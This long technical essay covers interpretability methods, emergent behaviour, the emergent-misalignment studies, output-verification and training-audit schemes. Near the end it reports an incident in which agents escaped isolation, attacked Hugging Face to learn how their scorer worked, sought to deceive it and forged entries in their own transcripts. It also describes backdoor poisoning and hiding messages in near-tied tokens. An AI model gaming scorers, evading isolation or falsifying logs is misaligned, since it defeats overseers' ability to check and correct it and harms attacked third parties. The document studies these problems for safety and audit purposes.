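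The usual defence is to allow only simple maps, which can do little of the model's computation themselves. For example, each feature in an attribution graph and each word in the Jacobian lens is a single direction. This defence assumes that models represent concepts as directions, which fits many experiments but may not hold everywhere. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

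Some rival explanations are also compatible with each other. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. In the network with two switches, each researcher correctly explains one half but mistakes it for the whole. Either could discover the mistake by deleting that half and seeing that the answers stay correct. This check doesn't help with the unit that computes either "and" or "or".

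Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer fixing a known fault, but less satisfactory for an auditor, because two explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on an untested one that causes harm.

Stricter tests can rule out some of the rival explanations. Wu and colleagues tried to base proofs on two earlier published explanations of the networks they studied, and neither gave a useful guarantee. Their own explanation gave one for nearly half of the networks. A proof that gives such a guarantee is stronger evidence than an intervention on a few chosen inputs, though so far it is available only for very small networks.

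### Judging a claimed circuit

A claim about a circuit needs a stated scope. The Dallas graph covers one prompt and one version of Claude, so it can't establish that the model answers all questions about capitals this way. The number of failed attempts also matters, because a successful example is weaker evidence if the researchers tried four prompts to find it.

Researchers should make their predictions before they run the tests. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before changing any of them, so they could not adapt the labels to the results. But in both Anthropic papers from March 2025, the researchers chose how strongly to change the features, and Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Such tests are more convincing when the researchers also report results at other strengths and layers and, for comparison,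 the effects of equally large changes in unrelated directions.

Removing a circuit tests whether the model needs it for a behaviour, while removing everything else tests whether the circuit is enough to produce that behaviour. Gao and colleagues' sparse circuits do well on both tests. The tests on the Dallas prompt show only that the main parts of its graph matter, because the graph needs error nodes and fixed attention patterns to reproduce the answer. Running the whole procedure on an untrained network is another useful check, because if the method finds the same circuit there, that circuit does not reflect anything the model learned.

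The hardest test uses prompts that were not used to find the circuit. If a model represents a country in one place and different mechanisms read it from there, the same replacement of France with China should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The replacement produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions that the lens misses.

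## Whether a complete low-level record would explain emergent behaviour

Better tools might close many of the gaps in these explanations. Suppose engineers had a complete record of a model, from its first random weight to its last token, with every training step, array and instruction linked so that anyone could replay any part of it. A user then asks why a chatbot fine-tuned on car-maintenance advice now suggests robbing a bank. Nobody designed this behaviour, and the record does not identify which of the events it contains caused it. How much the record helps depends partly on the sense in which the behaviour is emergent.

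### Scale, generalization and simulation

In 2022, Wei and colleagues used "emergent" for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have. On some tests, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, so nobody could have predicted the rise from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. As a model's accuracy on each token improves steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, its share of correct answers jumps from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

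The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden jump in ability. In 2024, Du and colleagues found tasks on which models performed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous. Whether or not the metric causes a jump, the jump is a difference between models, so a complete trace of one model could not reveal it.

Behaviour can also be emergent because training generalizes in an unexpected way, as in the bank robbery example. In this case the record does contain the cause, in the training examples and the weight changes they produced, but it is puzzling that advice about cars affected advice about money.

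In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau defined an outcome as weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulating them step by step. A standard example is Langton's ant, which walks on an endless grid of white squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, and changes the square's colour before moving on. For about 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular pattern. Then it starts to build a straight diagonal road, repeating the same 104 steps indefinitely. The only known way to discover this from the rules is to follow them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls processes that have no shortcut computationally irreducible.

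Replaying an irreducible process is the best way to derive its outcome. But a system may be irreducible in one respect and predictable in another. Once Langton's ant begins building its repeating road, a short calculation gives its position a million steps later. Getting a large model's exact answer generally requires running the model, but Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse model's circuit that the model would misjudge nested brackets in longer text.

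### A chip with every transistor visible

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much researchers can learn from a nearly perfect record of a processor without using what they know about its design. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, Atari's games console. The Visual6502 team had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

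Jonas and Kording simulated the start of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and studied the chip with the standard methods neuroscientists use on brains:

| Analysis | Finding | What is known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Force each transistor on and see whether the game starts | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | They belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders |
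| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | None of the five examples shown is directly related to brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Different regions have their own "rhythms", much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, but in Pitfall not the reverse | The influence runs both ways |
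| Summarize all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

In the first analysis, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from drawing their first picture. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The processor runs whatever code the game supplies, so what makes it play Donkey Kong is in the code, not in the transistors that only Donkey Kong needed. Accelerators are similar, with a model's weights in place of the game's code.

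Electrical engineering students learn a simple description of such a chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, uses an arithmetic unit to combine the contents of its registers, and stores the result. None of the analyses recovered this description, although the data included every instance of the chip performing these steps.

The experiment applied standard methods naively to a narrow range of activity, because the simulator was too slow to play the games. Jonas and Kording say it would have helped to have control over the exact code the chip was running, methods that look for a hierarchy of parts, and above all better theories. As an example of how theory helps, Krauss and Schilling (2020) note in *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* that anyone who had guessed that the chip did arithmetic would have known to look for one-bit adders.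 The record was still valuable, because the wiring diagram made the simulation possible.

### Why complete detail can be uninformative

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a person can understand a computing system. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate them with a cash register:

- **Computational:** the register adds up prices.
- **Algorithmic:** it represents prices in some form, such as decimal digits, and follows a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying.
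- **Implementation:** gears or electronic circuits carry out the procedure.

A mechanical register and an electronic one can follow the same procedure. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level thing. For example, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple computer can compute the same bits in OPEN-1B's training steps with different instructions on different circuits.

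Multiple realizability is the basis of an argument that a complete low-level record may explain nothing about behaviour:

1. The behaviour in question is usually a pattern across many runs, such as a tendency to give harmful advice.
2. The same pattern can occur with different instructions, different chips and even different weights.
3. A record of instructions includes every detail of the runs it covers, but nothing in it marks the details on which the pattern depends.
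4. Explaining the pattern means identifying those details and predicting what would happen if they changed.
5. A record can therefore determine every output and leave the pattern unexplained.

A complete low-level record would contain the information needed to explain emergent behaviour. With unlimited time, someone could rerun the model with every possible change and work out which details matter. But finding those details is a separate task from recording them, and recording more detail doesn't make it easier.

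Brain research offers some evidence that a complete low-level record would not be enough to explain emergent behaviour. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) describes how large projects to map the brain's connections failed to explain mental abilities from the maps, partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to a single function. Researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves.

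Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks are already in this position. They say we know essentially everything about the implementation level, because we have the weights and the formal specification, but still don't understand the system. Nvidia doesn't publish its tensor cores' rounding rules, so this overstates how much is public, but learning those rules has not brought anyone closer to explaining why a model gives bad advice.

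They also point out that an explanation has to be shorter than the data it explains, but that being shorter isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the data it compresses and doesn't explain it. Their hope for the field depends on a conjecture that the algorithms that let a network generalize are simple enough for people to understand. If the conjecture is false, even a perfect record won't lead to an explanation that people can understand.

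### Interventions, faithful abstraction and designers' concepts

Defenders of low-level records can answer that a complete record comes with complete access, because a person who can replay a run can also change one number in it and see what follows. Researchers used this method to confirm that Claude used "Texas" as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. The method works well for testing an idea someone already has. Jonas and Kording could disable any transistor more cleanly than a surgeon could disable a neuron, but without the idea of an adder they learned only which transistors were necessary. Vilas and colleagues criticise much interpretability research for stopping at the same stage. They cite a study in which knowing where a GPT model carried a fact did not tell researchers where to edit it.

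Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues have applied to neural networks, answers a different worry, that any high-level description is just a story told about the low-level facts. It defines when such a description is faithful. Let L be the network, H the proposed high-level account, and τ a map that translates the network's states into the account's variables. The account is faithful if, for every change *i* that the theory allows and the corresponding high-level change *i\**:

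τ(L after change *i*) = H after change *i\**

Changing the network and then translating it into the account must give the same result as translating it first and then making the change in the account.

Suppose a network adds three whole numbers, and we want to know whether it computes x + y first or y + z first. We can't tell from its outputs, because both methods give the same total, so we use the interchange test. We run the network on 10, 20 and 50, save the activations that seem to hold the first sum, and insert them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the network adds x and y first, the saved sum is 30 and the new output should be 30 + 3 = 33. If it adds y and z first, the saved sum is 70 and the new output should be 1 + 70 = 71. An output of 33 counts against the hypothesis that the network adds y and z first, even though that hypothesis predicts every ordinary output correctly. Ayonrinde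 and Jaburi similarly distinguish explanations that match only a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps.

Under causal abstraction, an account can therefore be correct without mentioning transistors. But someone still has to propose the account, and the result of testing it depends on which maps between the account and the network are allowed, as the interchange tests on untrained models showed.

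People do understand the 6502 chip, because its designers thought in terms of registers, adders and instructions, and anyone who learns these concepts can read the record. This suggests that Jonas and Kording showed only that a record is of little use without such concepts, which is a weaker claim than saying that records are uninformative.

This reply is right about the lower links of a trace. When engineers at ByteDance found that wrong numbers always came from unit 94 of a GPU, they could interpret the pattern because they knew the chip had such units. The engineers who build a model know what a matrix multiplication or an attention head is, but training determines what each one is used for, so they can't explain the learned weights in the same way. The reply therefore works for networks only if researchers can find suitable concepts some other way.

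### Bad code, bad character

Emergent misalignment is a good test because nobody designed it and several teams have tried to explain it by examining the models' internals. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole the user hadn't asked for. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

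Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and models trained on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user in the training examples had asked for it for a security course. The code alone therefore can't be responsible, and what it implies about the assistant's character seems to matter.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The answer that recommended robbing a bank came from a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car advice. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a model for wrong answers, although a reward contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a hint that training was drawing on something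 already present in the model.

To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then narrowed these down:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers, and measured how much each feature's average activity had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased the most.
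3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and checked whether it began to give misaligned answers, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and looked up the texts that activated them most.

The researchers named the most powerful of the ten features "toxic persona". It activates on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on chat prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Increasing this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

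Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious character is likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character helps the model match the fine-tuning examples. The model then also acquires the character's other habits. Some of the reasoning models they trained referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

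The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Measurable misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment was easy to reverse. GPT-4o's misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, of four examples each. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that a separate group of features, related to answering questions and giving advice, seems to protect against misalignment.

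### Evidence for and against the persona account

Other teams have since tested the explanation on models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice. The team then steered about 30 suspicious features in each model, and a fifth of them caused misalignment. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%, above the 35% that fine-tuning had produced. Features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened almost never caused misalignment.

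Vetter and colleagues next tried to trace the features back to training data. The models' own data is secret, so they searched a million documents from a public collection of web pages. The documents that activated the features most were often about villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably produce coherent misalignment, even when they were reformatted as answers to questions. Training on new questions and answers that another model wrote based on the documents raised misalignment to as much as 10%, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random documents. Finding documents that activate a feature doesn't establish where the model learned it.

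*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. Before any fine-tuning, four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions in the model. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

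Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the effect is ordinary generalization from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far a model's activations on each of 822 test prompts lay from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best layer in each case and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so individual answers are less predictable than the correlation suggests. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

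Li and colleagues' other evidence counts more strongly against one shared cause. When they removed the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. But when they instead removed from this medical model the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, its rate rose to 15.3%. They also told unmodified models to act evil, and found that distance from the training data made almost no difference, on average, to how harmful the answers were. The average makes this comparison look clearer than it is, because one of the four models, when told to act evil, showed the same pattern as fine-tuning.

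The two accounts may be partly compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character that appears mainly on prompts resembling the training data. Neither account fully explains why the model learns a broad change when a narrow one would do. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one proposal, that the broad change is more stable and achieves a lower loss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the question open and warns that the measured rates can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

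### Which links the explanation used

The researchers compared training datasets that differed in one respect, looked for features that changed in the activations, and altered those features to see whether behaviour changed too. They did not need a log of instructions or an exact replay.

An instruction log would have added almost nothing, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its code. If a standard model processes the same tokens with the same software before and after fine-tuning, it runs the same kernels in the same order. The two logs would differ only in their numbers, and researchers can already save the ones that matter, which are the weights and activations.

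The effect is also an example of multiple realizability. It has appeared in models from several companies, and Vetter and colleagues loaded theirs in a 4-bit format, which alters the weights far more than any difference in rounding between chips. So these models can't have a particular sequence of instructions in common.

The explanation links data to features and features to behaviour, but its weakest point is that it doesn't establish which weight changes strengthen the features. In the study of pre-existing directions, removing the directions from the activations prevented misalignment, but removing them from the weights' gradients left the misalignment rate at 26.6%. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the tendency towards misalignment either.

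Wang and colleagues' search also partly answers the objection that neural networks have no designers to supply concepts. The sparse autoencoder supplied 2.1 million candidate concepts, and people needed to interpret only a few. Because the misaligned behaviour had guided the search, the team repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activity increased the most. But the team acknowledges that this was a fairly easy case, with a brief fine-tuning run and an obvious change in behaviour that someone else had already discovered.

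### When the lowest layers matter

A layer belongs in an explanation if the differences that occur in it in practice change the behaviour. Engineers can test this by running the same model on another type of chip, or in 32-bit arithmetic, and counting the misaligned answers again. If the rate stays about the same, the explanation can leave out the chip and the rounding. If the rate drops to zero on the second chip, they should suspect the hardware, the compiler or the kernels before they study any features.

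The bug that made Claude drop its most probable token lay outside its weights, so an explanation of the bad answers in terms of Claude's features would have been wrong, however well it fitted them. Similarly, when a defective GPU corrupts a training run, the training data cannot explain the damage.

The answer can also depend on whether the aim is to explain a tendency or a single event. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of test questions, which barely changed their meaning. The harmfulness of a fine-tuned model's answers to a question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. When such small changes to a prompt have such large effects, explaining a particular answer requires the exact tokens the model received and the random numbers used to sample its response.

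An explanation of a harmful answer must also include the rounding if a near-tie between two tokens decided whether the answer was harmful. An exact replay can establish that this happened. Researchers would have to examine the weights and the training data to explain why a token that led to a harmful answer was nearly tied for most likely.

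## What a partial trace can establish

Few people who want a trace need all of it. A customer who suspects that a cloud company is running a cheaper version of the model she pays for needs only the links from weights to output. A hospital that sent its records to a contractor for fine-tuning needs the links from data to weights. The records worth keeping depend on the question:

| Question | Links needed | Records to keep | Cost | What stays unproved |
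|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was this output produced by the declared model? | Weights to output, for one run | Prompt and output tokens, weights, seed and sampling settings; for an exact check also chip type, software versions, layout and batch sizes | One extra pass through the text for each answer checked | Where the weights came from, and whether the answer is true or harmless |
| Did these weights come from the declared data? | Data and code to weights | The data in order, checkpoints, seeds, layout, and a hash for every step | Deterministic training, which took 13–50% longer in one system and over five times as long in another, plus the replay | Every step that nobody replayed, and whether the data is harmful |
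| Which component caused this fault? | The links on either side of the fault | Exact inputs, checksums of intermediate results, software versions, and which machine did what | From 4% to 684% more running time while recording, plus engineers' time | Whether a second fault has the same symptom |
| Why did the model act this way? | Weights to features to behaviour, and training data to weights | Transcripts, tool results, weights, activations and training checkpoints | Hours of work for one short prompt, and far more for a long incident | Whether another explanation fits as well, and what the model would do elsewhere |

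Swapping one part at a time can locate a faulty component, but a replay alone may miss it because the same kernel produces the same error. In an early OPEN-1B run, the 8-bit attention kernel returned zeros instead of the gradients for the queries, and a learned multiplier grew steadily to compensate. Donaghy and colleagues noticed the fault because the overall gradient began to rise slowly. A replay would not have revealed it, since every hash would have matched.

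### Checking which model wrote an answer

The strictest check is to repeat the run under the same five conditions and compare hashes of the intermediate results, which match only if the results are identical. But many companies won't disclose those conditions, and customers may want to compare providers that use different chips and software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for these cases that tolerates rounding differences.

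The provider and the checker first agree on a random seed. The seed fixes the noise that the software adds to each token's score before it picks the highest total, so an honest provider's choice can differ from the checker's only through small numerical differences in the scores. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it. For each token, the checker then computes:

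gap = highest total of any token - total of the token the provider reported

If both sides choose the same token, the gap is zero. Suppose the checker's totals are 14.20 for "Queens" and 14.17 for "New", and the provider reported "New". The gap of 0.03 could easily come from rounding, while a gap of 3 would be hard to explain. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages the rest over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from setups known to be honest.

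In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Many altered models also produce mostly the same tokens as the original, so a single answer may provide little evidence. The method needed about 300 tokens to detect, almost without error, that the weights had been compressed to 4 bits. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the cache of earlier tokens typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Neither test requires extra work from the provider. Outsiders can also test any open-weight model by requesting answers at temperature zero, which involves no random noise and so requires no shared seed.

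A simpler check measures the average probability that the trusted model assigns to the provider's tokens. It needs no shared seed, but a dishonest provider can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original's, this check did little better than guessing, while the check with a shared seed still worked.

Someone also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, one common software library deviated from the reference about as much as compressing the cache did. The team left the library out of the main comparison because accepting it would have meant accepting the compression too. Even with the library excluded, differences between two types of GPU hid the use of a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. On matching hardware, the method detected the wrong temperature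 within a few thousand tokens.

Providers can also send a fingerprint of the model's activations, made by multiplying them by a shared random matrix that reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. These fingerprints revealed 4-bit compression after two tokens. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider could produce the answer some other way, run it through the declared model, and send the correct fingerprint.

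Cankaya objects to any check that tolerates differences, because a dishonest operator can exploit the tolerance. A server could hide a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens, each of which looks like a rounding difference. An exact comparison prevents this leak, while statistical checks can only limit it. The remaining leak matters little to a customer who suspects compression, but more in the case Cankaya has in mind, an agreement between rival countries to restrict AI development, where each side expects the other to exploit any gap.

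Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove mathematically that a particular set of weights produced an output, without revealing the weights. The checker doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the company's hardware. But the proofs take a long time to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. A 2024 system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds of proving for each forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, or more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Proofs have since become faster, according to Cankaya, but Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, still consider them too demanding for routine training of large models.

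### What a random sample can miss

Recomputing a training run takes far more work than checking an answer, so auditors often recompute only a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 - (1 - p)ᵏ

If a fraction p of the records is false, each check misses with probability 1 - p, and the audit fails only if every check misses. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks find at least one about 96% of the time. The same number of checks works about as well for a run of a hundred million steps as for one of a hundred thousand. Cheating to save money is easier to detect, because it has to happen often to be worthwhile. If a provider skips one step in ten, 30 checks have about a 96% chance of catching it.

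Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare tampering. If only one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps is false, checking 3,200 steps finds it about 4% of the time, and a 96% chance of finding it would require checking 96% of the run. Checking later steps doesn't help, because the trainer may have computed them correctly from the altered weights. The 250 documents that can plant a backdoor would fit in that one false step. Random sampling is therefore good protection against a lazy provider, but ruling out tampering by a malicious one who needs only a few examples requires checking every step.

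The formula also assumes that an auditor can check each step separately. OPEN-1B's checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so reaching 3,200 randomly scattered steps would mean recomputing about three-quarters of the run, and the auditor might as well compare the hashes of all the recomputed steps. Checking 32 whole stretches between checkpoints takes much less compute, about 800 hours on one H100. This works about as well as separate checks if the false steps are scattered through the run, but if they are all in one stretch, the chance of finding them is again only 4%.

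Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. If a cheating provider has a 4% chance of being caught, a fine of more than 25 times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. Su and colleagues use this idea in their audit system, where the provider pays a deposit in advance and loses it if a check fails. They assume that providers act to maximize their income, but a saboteur who wants a backdoor in a hospital's model may be willing to lose the deposit.

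### ReplayAudit: choosing where to look

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, tried to improve on a purely random sample. Their system is for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model with LoRA, and it works as follows:

1. At each training step, the provider computes a hash that covers the model's state, the batch of data, the loss, and the size of the weight update. Each hash also depends on the previous one, which fixes their order. The provider regularly saves a complete checkpoint, every five steps in the main tests.
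2. When training ends, the provider seals the records, so that any later change would be detectable. Only then does the auditor draw the random numbers that decide which steps to check.
3. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual the reported losses and update sizes are. About four-fifths of the sample comes from the most unusual 15% of steps, and the rest comes from all the remaining records.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, recomputes the steps from there, and compares the results bit for bit.

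Sealing stops the provider from changing the records later, but they may have been false from the start. An unusual number isn't evidence of cheating. The ranking is only a way to choose which records to check, and replay is needed to establish whether they are true.

In a 100-step test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the team planted a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random by this method. The first seven passed. The eighth had the false update size; the provider had reported zero, but the replay gave 0.085. The auditor stopped there. Separate checks aimed at the other two errors found both. Training took about six minutes, and the audit took less than two and a half.

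Whether the ranking saves work depends on the kind of cheating. The team calculated how many steps an auditor would have to sample for a 90% chance of picking an altered one, then timed audits of that size on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the provider had quadrupled the learning rate at five steps, those steps tended to look unusual, and the ranking reduced the sample from 37 steps to 12 and the audit time by 49%. When the provider had skipped five updates, those steps did not stand out, so the ranking directed most of the sample to other steps. The auditor then needed 46 steps instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer. The team also calculated these sample sizes using its knowledge of which steps had been altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider who knows the ranking rule can also evade it by reporting smooth, unremarkable numbers.

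Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the whole recording system added 13.4–49.9% to training time, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the increase came from the deterministic kernels, while hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

Several assumptions limit what a passed audit means. The auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, and access to the data and the model's state. The provider must not be able to predict the random numbers or collude with the auditor. In the full design, the numbers come from a public source that neither side controls, but the tested version generated them locally. An audit also covers only the steps it recomputes. Every check will still pass if the provider openly used harmful data.

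Su and colleagues avoid the need for matching chips by allowing small differences in the gradients. They ran honest training on ten GPUs, measured how much the gradients differed, and set a limit based on the results. In an audit, several checkers recompute randomly chosen stretches and reject any whose gradients differ by more than the limit. This added 14.3% to the computation for training. In one test, saving the evidence only every 2,000 steps reduced storage almost 2,000-fold. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limit. But the system isn't meant to detect every deviation within the limit, and its users have to trust that most of the checkers are honest and that someone set the limit fairly. An auditor who has the right chip can avoid both assumptions by doing an exact replay.

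### Investigating what 1,200 agents did

The largest public attempt so far to trace behaviour examined a group of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to its records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, also took part in the investigation.

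The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them and tested the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

With two sources, the team could check whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity.

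These records let METR establish the order of events, which agents gave work to others, and how quickly the attack spread. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The investigators could also read the agents' stated reasons. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to deceive the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't.

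That belief led the agents to work on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries they faked. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. A trace of this kind is trustworthy only if the system under investigation can't write to the log, for example because a separate machine keeps it.

There was also so much material that the team used AI agents to read the transcripts. This took most of the roughly $400,000 in computing credits that the team used during its six days at OpenAI. The AI readers overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the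 readers had deliberately misled the investigators. Some simple facts also remained unexplained, such as why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

The team recorded the behaviour well but could not repeat it. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so the team could not give the model the same messages again, or change one and see what happened. The agents' written reasoning is evidence of why they acted, but without such experiments nobody can tell how closely it reflects the computation that produced their actions.

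The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes, including whether particular reinforcement-learning runs rewarded the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would need the training records as well as the transcripts, so a company that keeps only the transcripts and the final weights will have lost much of the evidence.

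### Correct execution is not safe behaviour

The most serious misuse of a partial trace is to treat proof that a computation ran correctly as proof that its result is safe. If OpenAI had verified every token its agents wrote in July, the check would have shown that the declared models wrote them with the declared settings, and the attack would have counted as correct execution.

Training audits have the same limit. Training on insecure code turned GPT-4o malicious, but that training would pass an audit if the trainer had declared the code. A safety claim needs evidence about behaviour, such as tests on many prompts or an explanation that correctly predicts new cases.

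Proof of correct execution can still make evidence from safety tests more useful. A safety institute may test a model for a month and find nothing alarming, but its results are weak evidence about a customer's chatbot if the company has since replaced or compressed the weights. A check like the one in *DiFR* can show that the customer is using the tested model. The customer then has only as much assurance as the institute's tests provide.

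An auditor can also make the opposite mistake of treating every mismatch as an attack. Driver updates and changes of chip can cause them too, so the auditor will soon have to ignore most mismatches.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The company that provides a system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws say otherwise. The rules are most specific for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

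These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

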